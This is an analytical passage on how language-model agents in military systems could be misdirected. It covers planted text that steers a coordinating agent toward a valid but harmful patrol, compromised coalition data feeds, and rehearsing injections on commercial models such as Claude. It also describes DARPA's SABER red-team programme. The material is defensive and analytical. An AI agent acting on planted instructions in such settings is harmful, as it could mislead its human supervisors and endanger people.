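Most of the evidence about misdirected language-model agents comes from civilian software that could browse the web, open files and run code. Some of the same attacks should be harder against military agent groups, because a closed network shuts out most of the internet, fixed message formats leave less room for persuasive text, and a person may have to approve the use of weapons. These barriers would stop many of the attacks in the experiments, such as those that fetched a malicious program from a web page, but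 they might not stop an attack that makes the coordinating agent choose a valid but harmful patrol.

Human approval may also provide less protection as the work speeds up, because people have less time to notice an inconsistency. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes African Lion, a May exercise in Morocco in which US staff used the Maven platform. An officer said that a decision took three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person still approved the target and ordered the strike.

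Coalition partners can make a group easier to attack. Thirty partner nations took part in African Lion, although CBS News doesn't say whether they supplied data to Maven. If 30 partners each fed reports into a shared picture, and each feed independently had a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised feed would be 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%. A coalition can limit the damage by checking partners' reports against one another, but partners may be unwilling to reveal how they obtained their reports, which makes it harder to keep a provenance record.

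Commercial components help attackers too. According to military and industry sources who spoke to CBS News, Maven's interface relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic sells versions of Claude to the public, so an enemy could test planted text on those first. The military system may have different instructions, tools and safeguards, so text that worked in testing might still fail against Maven. The Pentagon might also replace the model, since CBS News reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

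The weakness shown in civilian experiments is more likely to carry over to military systems than the success rates are. A language model reads instructions and data in the same text wherever it runs, but how often planted text changes its behaviour depends on the rest of the system. Success rates against military systems could also be higher than the civilian figures, because many experiments used fixed wording against default settings, while a state could spend months adapting an attack to one system.

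### What SABER will measure

DARPA created SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to provide some of the missing military evidence. It funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

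The main measure is the red team's effectiveness. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says this depends on how far the team degrades both the vehicle and the decisions of the person supervising it. The team's computing use and development costs also count. The exercises will vary how much the team knows about its target and test how hard the attacks are to detect. The results would help answer RAND's question of whether an attack is worth the effort.

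They would reveal much less about the integration layer. SABER excludes language models, and contractors can assume that the vehicles operate independently, though DARPA may also test swarms. The red team may attack communication paths and software if this affects a vehicle's AI, but cyberattacks on the defenders' command nodes are outside the programme. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes programme manager Nathaniel Bastian warning that people have focused too much on the model and should also consider sensors, data pipelines and links. SABER tests more of that chain than most laboratory studies do, but it does not test the agent that assigns the tasks.

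DARPA does not appear to have published any results by October 2026. It planned a 24-month programme, with four months for preparation, nine for work on ground vehicles, about nine for drones and a short closing stage. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one contract awarded in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract in May. If the schedule began with the February award, the drone exercises would end in late 2027. The exercises require Secret clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the most useful findings may never become public.
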